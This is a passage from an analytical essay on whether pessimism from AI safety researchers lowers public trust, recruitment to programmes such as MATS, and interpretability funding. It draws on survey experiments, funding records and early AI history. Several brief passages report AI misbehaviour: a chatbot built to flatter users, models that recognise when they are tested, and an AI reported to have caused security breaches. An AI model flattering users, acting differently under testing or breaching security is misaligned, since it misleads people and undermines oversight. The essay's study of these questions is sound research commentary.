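The likelihood terms would work badly for catastrophes. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from one chance in a hundred to one in a billion, and most people would board an aircraft with the second chance of crashing but not the first. A developer that rates a catastrophic risk as "very low" needs to give a number, or at least an upper limit, because readers' guesses could differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

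### Warnings about chatbots

Recent experiments have tested warnings about AI itself. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 American adults sample conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. One group saw only the usual warning, "AI can make mistakes". The others first read cards about particular risks, each with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it.

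The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a 5-point scale ($d$ = −0.45). Cards about health-specific risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. Explaining how language models come to make such mistakes had no clear additional effect. One participant knew that chatbots weren't fully accurate but hadn't known "how convincingly it could be presented as facts". Another misread a privacy example and concluded that the AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

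This fall in trust may have been an improvement. Among people who saw only the usual line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most. The cards brought the least knowledgeable people's trust closer to that of people who knew more. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to use a chatbot, and the experiment didn't measure whether they made better decisions about when to use one. Many said they would verify important answers, but few said how they would do it.

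Lighter warnings have had weaker effects. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A label saying only that it was an AI had no significant effect on what they thought of it. Labels that warned of flattery or its effects lowered trust slightly ($d$ between −0.11 and −0.18), but did little to change how much the chatbot's advice swayed people. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appeared while people used chatbots. People scrutinised individual answers more, but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. Since the researchers compared one period with the next, they couldn't attribute every change to the warnings.

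All these experiments measured trust in a product, but a company's warning could lower trust in its product while raising trust in the company. In the experiments on statistics, people often trusted a number less without thinking any worse of the people who produced it. Zhou and colleagues did not ask about the developer, so we don't know whether participants lost trust in the developer too.

In the nearest evidence about organisations, disclosure reduced trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less after they disclosed their use of AI. So honesty can reduce trust, but this may not apply to researchers who disclose the limits of their tests. Admitting to using AI may seem like admitting to a shortcut, whereas a researcher who reports that a test misses 40% of problems has done extra work to find that out.

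There appears to be no published experiment on whether admitting limits changes trust in AI developers or safety researchers. Even research on ordinary users of AI systems is at an early stage. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes itself as an initial step towards testing whether stating a system's limitations helps people trust the system to the right degree.

### A bleak talk at Harvard

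One small study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), measured how an audience reacted to a pessimistic message about AI. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and matched the answers of 89 people.

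The 89 participants twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the shift, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people gave the same answer both times.

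Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it. Perhaps the experts had heard the arguments before, or found the counterarguments more convincing, but two people are too few to tell. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, which is a little worrying because they had spent an hour on a subject that experts still dispute.

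The share of the audience who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. This is weak evidence against the theory that people stop caring about a problem when they hear it is nearly hopeless. But the survey didn't measure whether they thought the problem was solvable or whether they planned to do anything about it.

The audience was far from typical, since these people had chosen to attend an evening about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey, although the earlier question didn't include the assumption about unimpeded companies. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees are in the matched sample. There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with Soares, who was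 the speaker and also co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. The survey also didn't measure how much people trusted Soares, so it can't show whether pessimism makes people trust a speaker less.

The wider public is worried too. In AP-NORC's "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" (October 2026), 64% of US adults held that view and 8% thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, which Our World in Data reported in November 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A researcher who admits that alignment methods are unreliable is therefore probably addressing a public that is already worried. But people can be very concerned about a risk they consider improbable, so these percentages aren't comparable with the estimates at Harvard. They also don't measure trust in the researchers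 who work on the problem.

### From unemployment figures to AI companies

The results on ranges should carry over best to claims that resemble statistics, such as the detection rate measured on planted problems or the share of attacks that a filter blocks. Readers who accept a range around an unemployment rate would probably not object to one around a detection rate, as long as they know what was counted.

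These findings carry over less well to doubt about whether a test measures the right thing, which usually matters more. The 2019 review calls this indirect uncertainty, meaning doubt about the evidence behind a number. The experiments with ranges tested only direct uncertainty, which is doubt about the number itself. Kerr and colleagues' 2022 paper describes mixed results for the indirect kind. In some studies, people trusted a claim less when they learned it rested on low-quality research, while in others, scientists who disclosed the limitations of their work kept or even gained credibility.

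Researchers don't agree on a number for some claims. Their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from very small to nearly certain, and no survey can settle the question as it could settle an unemployment rate. A range of "between 1% and 90%" lacks the precision that seemed to protect trust in the statisticians, and listeners may hear it as a vague hedge. If each researcher gives a narrow range and the ranges don't overlap, the public hears experts quarrelling. Researchers can still say what their estimate is based on and what would change it, but nobody has tested whether this protects trust.

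The other big difference is commercial interest. The statistics in these experiments came from unnamed official reports or civil servants, and officials gain little if readers believe a particular figure. An AI company gains a great deal if people believe that its model is safe, and perhaps something if they believe that it is dangerously powerful. Listeners might find an admission of weakness more credible because it goes against the company's interest. Or they might take it for legal cover, as they reasonably could when Anthropic tells investors in a filing that many things "could" go wrong. The experiments give no reason to expect one reaction over the other.

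Most of these experiments also asked for people's reactions immediately after a single message, so they couldn't measure what happens when a confident claim turns out to be wrong. The 2019 review gives an example. In 2002 the British government published a case against Iraq that left out or weakened the intelligence services' warnings about their evidence, and investigators later found no active weapons of mass destruction. A reader who compared the document with a more cautious version in 2002 might well have trusted the confident one more, and an experiment that ended there would have missed most of the harm.

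Stating uncertainty can also improve decisions, which is a better reason to state it than winning trust. In another experiment from the review, people played the part of a company deciding whether to pay to salt icy roads. Those who saw the uncertainty in the weather forecast were better at deciding when to salt and when to save the money than those who saw a single prediction, and they trusted the forecast more. They could use the forecast only because they knew what salting was for. An official who receives a detection rate similarly needs to know what it means for the decision to release a model.

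Researchers could test the missing case by showing people a developer's statement about a safety test in one of four versions: a plain assurance, a best estimate with a range, a vague hedge, or the range followed by an outside expert's objection. They would then ask separately about trust in the result, the developer and safety researchers in general, and whether the developer should release the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ between two groups, an experiment needs roughly $16/d^2$ people in each. For an effect of 0.15, that is about 700 people per version, or 2,800 in total. Paying each participant $6, as Zhou and colleagues did, would cost about $17,000. Recruiting enough officials and funders would be much harder.

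## What surveys and funding records show about recruitment and money

Nearly every count of people, papers and money in interpretability went up after a series of pessimistic statements in 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs in March, Nanda argued in May that interpretability was unlikely to become highly reliable, and the team announced in December that it was turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The increases show that the statements didn't cause a collapse in recruitment or funding, but each number might have risen further without them.

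### Headcounts and papers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 300 full-time-equivalent researchers worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in September 2025. The same analyst had earlier fitted a curve to the 2022 data that predicted 484 for 2025. The actual 2025 count was 620, 28% above the prediction, but some of the difference may come from a longer search that found organisations the 2022 list had missed.

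These are rough counts. The list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. It also covers only organisations that the analyst recognised as working on safety, and one reader objected that it leaves out many academics who work on safety without using the label. The organisations it classes under interpretability have about 122 people in total, which is close to Ho's guess of fewer than 150, but the agreement is partly luck because the total includes all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers and none of Google DeepMind's 30.

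Another reader noticed that the growth curves seemed to flatten in 2025. The analyst explained that it was only September, so the data didn't include organisations that would be founded later that year. The flattening therefore may not reflect damage from pessimism, even though the timing fits.

Paper submissions have grown much faster than headcounts. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) report in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* that the field's main workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. They organised the workshop and often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. They confirmed with an AI-text detector that AI-written papers had become more common.

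This makes submissions a poor measure of how many people have joined. Papers with a single author, which were more likely to be AI-written, rose from 9% of submissions to 24%. Without them, submissions still rose nearly fivefold, from about 130 in 2024 to about 610 in 2026, but teams use AI to write papers too. Attendance is harder to inflate. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 workshop, reports that over 600 people attended in 2025. They planned the 2026 workshop partly around the dispute between pragmatic and ambitious research.

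If interpretability shrinks one day, it may be hard to tell why from such counts. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that research directions rarely just die out and that other fields usually absorb them. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback went from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because the method stopped being a safety topic and became standard practice. An engineer who uses probes to monitor a commercial model may no longer count as an interpretability researcher, even though the work continues.

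### Applications to MATS

Applications come closer to measuring whether newcomers are discouraged. MATS is a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives these totals:

| Cohort | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2025 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
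| Winter 2026 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

Applications for the winter 2026 cohort were 48% higher than for the previous winter's, and summer applications grew by 23% and then 52%. Applications fell by 11% between summer 2025 and winter 2026, just after Nanda's essay and interview, but the previous winter cohort had also attracted fewer applicants than the summer before it. The bleak statements by company staff in autumn 2026 came too late to affect any of these figures.

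The totals cover all of MATS's subjects, so they can't show whether applicants moved away from interpretability in particular. Even a breakdown by subject would be hard to interpret, because MATS had its own reasons for reducing its focus on interpretability. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* announced a plan to make the subject less dominant, and MATS reduced interpretability's share of the January to March 2025 cohort. That cohort started before Google DeepMind published its negative results, so comparing the number of interpretability fellows in 2024 and 2025 would show a fall that those results could not have caused.

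Places are also much scarcer than applicants. MATS had 31 fellows in its Summer 2022 cohort and planned for 120 in Summer 2026, about one place for every 18 applications. If pessimism had put off a fifth of the applicants, MATS would still have filled every place. The number of mentors and the budget limit the number of new researchers, at least through this route. Discouragement could still do harm by changing who applies, for instance by putting off the people with the best alternatives.

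The reported fall in MATS applicants with doctorates may be due to missing data. People with doctorates made up 28% of applicants for winter 2026 but only 8% for summer 2026, which would mean a fall from about 360 people to about 180 while total applicants rose by 70%. But the education levels reported for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, while those for the previous cohort add up to 101% because of rounding. The missing quarter is about 550 people, more than enough to account for the drop. MATS calls the decline modest.

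Whether people stay matters even more. In a notice for the summer 2026 programme, MATS wrote that 80% of those who had graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. It later gave a figure of 75% for everyone who had graduated before 2026, this time for "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The second figure includes an extra year of graduates, some of whom may still have been studying or looking for work, and it may use a different definition, so the drop isn't evidence that graduates became discouraged. MATS didn't give people's reasons for leaving with either figure.

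No published survey appears to cover why a representative group of former safety researchers left. Surveying only current researchers would give a misleading answer, because anyone who found the pessimism unbearable would already have left.

### What holds other experts back

Most AI researchers don't work on safety, so their objections matter for recruitment too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. About 10% of the 1,090 people invited by email took part.

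Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Here are five of them:

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
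| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

(The second row says "human-level AI" where the survey used "AGI", defined as AI that outperforms the best human scientists.) The common objections are that the danger is distant or exaggerated, or that the AI could easily be switched off. People who hold these views need a reason to think the problem is serious, and a more optimistic account of progress in alignment research would not give them one.

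Field's nine statements don't include the claim that alignment is hopeless. Field took them from the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, so hopelessness apparently wasn't among those. This is only weak evidence that hopelessness doesn't put people off, since the interviewers had presented arguments that AI is dangerous, not that nobody can make it safe. Field also didn't ask whether anyone had considered a career in safety.

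The survey included a small persuasion experiment in which each participant read one of four texts: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why alignment is hard, the computer scientist Bill Joy's general warning about technology, a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Participants were slightly more worried on average after reading, but the four texts did not differ significantly in their effects on beliefs.

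The survey was too small to show that the texts work equally well. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. By the $16/d^2$ rule of thumb, groups of 22 are large enough to detect only effects of about $d = 0.85$ or more. Most messages change opinions far less than that. A vague hedge, for example, lowered trust in a number by 0.55, and this survey could easily have missed an effect of that size.

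Field suggests that sceptics may mainly be unfamiliar with safety research. People who knew more about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek similar things such as self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in this opinion. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are worried have more reason to read about the subject. The abstract overstates the gap in knowledge. It states that 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

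### A message of doom in 63 countries

The closest large experiment on motivation comes from climate research. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention presented facts about the effects of climate change in the "doom and gloom" style of many news stories. The researchers then measured people's beliefs, their support for climate policies, their willingness to share climate information on social media, and how long they kept at a tedious number-checking task that paid for real trees.

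The gloomy message raised willingness to share information by about 12%, more than any other intervention. It also reduced how much work people did on the tree-planting task. If alignment worked the same way, bleak statements would get plenty of attention online but fewer people would do the research.

The two measures differ in how much effort they require, and this part of the result probably transfers best. A first application to MATS takes an hour or two, which is closer to the few seconds it takes to share a post than to five years of work on a hard problem. So applications could rise after a frightening message even if the same message made people give up sooner. The Harvard audience, whose support for reducing AI risk rose after Soares's talk, also only had to tick a box. Neither applications nor survey answers measure how pessimism affects research, so someone would have to study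 the research directly.

The fall in effort is less certain to transfer. None of the 11 interventions increased work on the task, and several others also reduced it, including some that weren't gloomy. People who have just read or written about the climate may have less patience for checking numbers, so the extra demand on their time may have mattered more than the gloomy message.

The message also described how bad climate change would be, while most of the disputed statements about interpretability are more like a claim that solar panels would never work. How frightening people find a danger doesn't determine whether they are eager to work on it or see no point in trying. The participants were also members of the public doing a one-off task that needed no training, whereas alignment researchers choose their work, get paid for it and often enjoy the puzzles. The experiment is a good reason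 to measure effort separately from interest, but it can't show how large the effect would be for researchers.

### Where the money went

Funding for interpretability and alignment comes from several kinds of funder with different aims. These are some of the larger sums announced around the time of the negative statements:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | About $40 million | Open Philanthropy's call for proposals in technical AI safety |
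| April 2025 | $50 million | Investment in Goodfire |
| July 2025 | Over £15 million | Launch of the UK-led Alignment Project |
| February 2026 | $150 million | Further investment in Goodfire |
| February 2026 | £27 million | New total for the Alignment Project |

Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and its call for research proposals included several interpretability topics. It announced the call a month before Google DeepMind's negative results, so the call is evidence only of funding interest before those results. Nobody seems to have published figures over time that separate philanthropic grants for interpretability from other safety grants before and after March 2025. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether donors lost interest.

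The UK government's global fund for alignment research grew quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) gives its size as over £15 million. By the following February it had reached £27 million, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this, so companies paid for a good part of the growth. The first round supported about 60 projects, with grants of up to £1 million each, according to the AI Security Institute's page on the fund. Because the fund covers alignment research from many disciplines, it can't show what officials thought of interpretability.

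Venture capital did go to interpretability specifically. Goodfire announced its first large round in *Announcing Our $50M Series A*, weeks after the negative results, but investors had probably decided before they read them. The next round is more informative, because by then Nanda's doubts and the Google DeepMind team's change of plan were public. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (2026), Goodfire announced a round of $150 million, about four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

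Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion, but only $150 million was new money to spend, and the company didn't promise to spend it all on safety. In its announcement, it offered customers better ways to train models and a way to extract scientific discoveries from them. It cited a halving of a language model's false statements and a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Nanda doubted that interpretability would reliably catch a deceptive superintelligence, but an investor could fully agree with his essay and still buy shares, because customers such as hospitals don't need interpretability to do that.

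Goodfire used the limits of current knowledge to attract investment. The announcement called every leading model a "black box" and described current ways of shaping models' behaviour as prone to bizarre failures. A few months earlier, Goodfire's chief executive, Ho, had called for "radically more investment, energy, and talent" in interpretability. Admitting ignorance can help a field raise money if funders think more research would reduce it, but saying that the research will never succeed could have a very different effect.

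In November 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI's leaders had spoken to Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Chinese news site IT之家 adds in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that the companies didn't agree on an acquisition, because Goodfire's managers thought it would be worth more if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers. An acquisition would have paid Goodfire's shareholders but might not have increased the research budget.

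Optimism may have helped persuade OpenAI to let Goodfire and three other organisations examine its models from the inside. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work. But the talks began months before Cammarata published his essay on readable neurons, and OpenAI had a more pressing reason to want help. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described OpenAI as under pressure at the time of the agreement from its own incidents, a lawsuit by the state of California and commitments it had made to the White House.

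### Perceptrons and the Lighthill report

People who worry about discouragement often point to two episodes in the history of AI when a famous critique appeared shortly before funding became scarce.

The first critique concerned the perceptron, a simple learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and gives the answer "yes" if the sum is above a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines can't do some simple tasks. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. With weights $a$ and $b$ and threshold $t$, it needs

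$$a > t, \qquad b > t, \qquad 0 \le t, \qquad a + b \le t$$

The first two conditions give $a + b > 2t$. Since $t$ isn't negative, $2t$ is at least $t$, so $a + b$ is above $t$, which contradicts the last condition. Training can't change this. Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. For example, they showed that a perceptron that detects whether the number of black dots in a picture is odd must have a component that takes every dot as input.

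A network with an extra layer can easily do the two-input task. Minsky and Papert knew this, but their "intuitive judgment" was that extending perceptrons to several layers would be "sterile", and they called it an important problem to find out whether they were right. They were wrong, since today's language models are networks with many layers. Their book proved a limit of one kind of machine and guessed about a much larger family, but many readers remembered both claims as proven.

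Neural networks attracted little American funding in the 1970s, and people commonly blame Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, *Perceptrons*. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the book's proofs left room for different interpretations. He argues that people came to read them as showing that neural networks had no future because a rival approach, programming computers to manipulate symbols, was winning funding and prestige. Some leading groups had also moved on before 1969. For example, the Stanford Research Institute team that had built neural networks was already working on a robot called Shakey. Minsky and Papert wrote in the 1988 edition that progress had practically stopped before their book because the field lacked adequate theories. That claim fits the dates, though they had an obvious interest in making it.

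The second critique came from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician whom Britain's Science Research Council had asked to assess AI. His report, published in 1973, approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but harshly criticized the work meant to connect the two, especially general-purpose robots. He argued that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly. He also wrote that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised".

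British support for AI fell afterwards, and robotics at Edinburgh suffered badly. This looks like a stronger case than *Perceptrons*, because the report went directly to the people who controlled the money. But *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council had steered the supposedly independent report in its early stages. If officials already had doubts, they might have cut the funding anyway and used the report to justify the cuts. Other countries had their own reasons to cut. In 1969, the US Congress had told the Defense Department to stop paying for research without a direct military purpose.

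The size of the slump is also in doubt. Haigh (2023) argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* that the AI community kept growing through the 1970s even though some projects lost their funding, so there may have been no general collapse for historians to explain.

Another explanation for the cuts is that researchers had promised too much. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled that researchers who fell short of their promises to the American defence research agency felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. Lighthill explicitly complained about researchers' promises, so the overclaiming came before his criticism and gave him something to criticise.

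Blaming the cuts on broken promises fits the records somewhat better than blaming them on critics, but both explanations have the same weakness. People remember the promises that came before a cut and rarely count the extravagant ones that funders forgave, though AI researchers have made plenty of those. To show that broken promises cause cuts, a historian would need to compare many fields that promised different amounts and delivered similar results. There are only two or three cases from the 1970s, and people picked them because they ended badly.

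### Why the trends can't settle it

Several other things changed while researchers were being pessimistic, and most of them would have increased recruitment and funding. AI became far more capable, which made the work seem more urgent. The public was worried, and governments responded with money and rules. AI companies grew richer and needed people who could explain their models' failures. Any of these changes could hide a loss of recruits or funding caused by pessimism.

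Some of the things that increase funding also make researchers pessimistic. If a model recognises tests, researchers have a reason to doubt their methods and its developer has a reason to spend more on them. Pessimism and funding would then rise together even if neither affected the other. Growth can also lead to discouraging advice, such as Nanda's suggestion that newcomers consider less crowded areas. In the interview with Wiblin, he worried that too few people were excited about solving alignment itself, which is a concern about the problems people choose rather than the number of people joining the field.

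The programmes also change. According to its autumn 2026 call, MATS has moved from two cohorts a year to three and added tracks in field-building and biosecurity. Three deadlines a year could spread the same people over more cohorts, and the new tracks could attract people who would never have applied for interpretability. The winter 2027 fellowship also pays more than the summer 2026 one.

Researchers could try to remove these influences by comparing interpretability with other safety research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that applications for interpretability rise from 400 to 600 after a pessimistic statement, while applications for other safety topics rise by 80%, from 500 to 900. If interpretability applications had also risen by 80%, there would have been 720, so the statement seems to have reduced them by 120.

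But some of the missing applicants may have applied for other safety topics. If 60 did, the other topics would have grown only to 840 applications (68%) without the statement. At that rate, interpretability would have received 672, so the real shortfall is 72. Of those 72 people, 60 are still working towards safety and 12 have left. The simple comparison would have overstated the loss tenfold because it counted people who changed topic as having given up.

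### An experiment that could isolate the effect

A training programme could avoid most of these problems by deciding at random what its applicants read. Everyone who starts an application for interpretability would see one of two introductions. Both would describe the same tools and known failures, but only one would include a leading researcher's forecast that the field will probably not reach its most ambitious goal. Both introductions have to be true, and the programme should show everyone the version with the forecast before they accept a place.

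The researchers would record who finishes the application, who switches to another safety topic and who leaves altogether. They should also measure effort, such as the time people spend on an optional research exercise, and check a year later who is still in the field. The climate experiment suggests that these results could conflict.

The experiment would need a lot of people. If a share $p$ of applicants normally finish, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of $\delta$, each group needs about

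$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

If half normally finish, detecting a fall from 50% to 45% takes about 1,600 people per group, or 3,200 in total. MATS received 2,210 completed applications for its largest cohort, across all topics, so the experiment would need several programmes, or several years at one. Detecting a fall to 40% would take only 800 people in total. Effects on whether people stay in the field for a year would be much harder to detect, because so few applicants get a place.

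This design would still miss people who had given up before they opened the application. To reach them, researchers could offer a talk to university AI clubs, including the forecast for half of the clubs and omitting it for the rest. They would have to assign whole clubs at random, since students talk to one another. Students in the same club are also likely to react alike, so 50 clubs of 20 members would provide less information than 1,000 unconnected students. Students in both groups could also read Yudkowsky online, so the experiment would measure the effect of one more pessimistic statement on people who have probably heard several.

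To test the effect on funders, the researchers could take real grant proposals and write two accurate limitations sections for each, one with the forecast of failure and one without. Reviewers would see only one version of each proposal, score the proposals, and divide an imaginary budget among them. This would take far fewer people than the experiment on applicants because each reviewer could score twenty proposals, though one reviewer's scores would not be fully independent. A funder that tried this with a small part of its real budget would also learn whether reviewers move the money to other safety research or out of the field.
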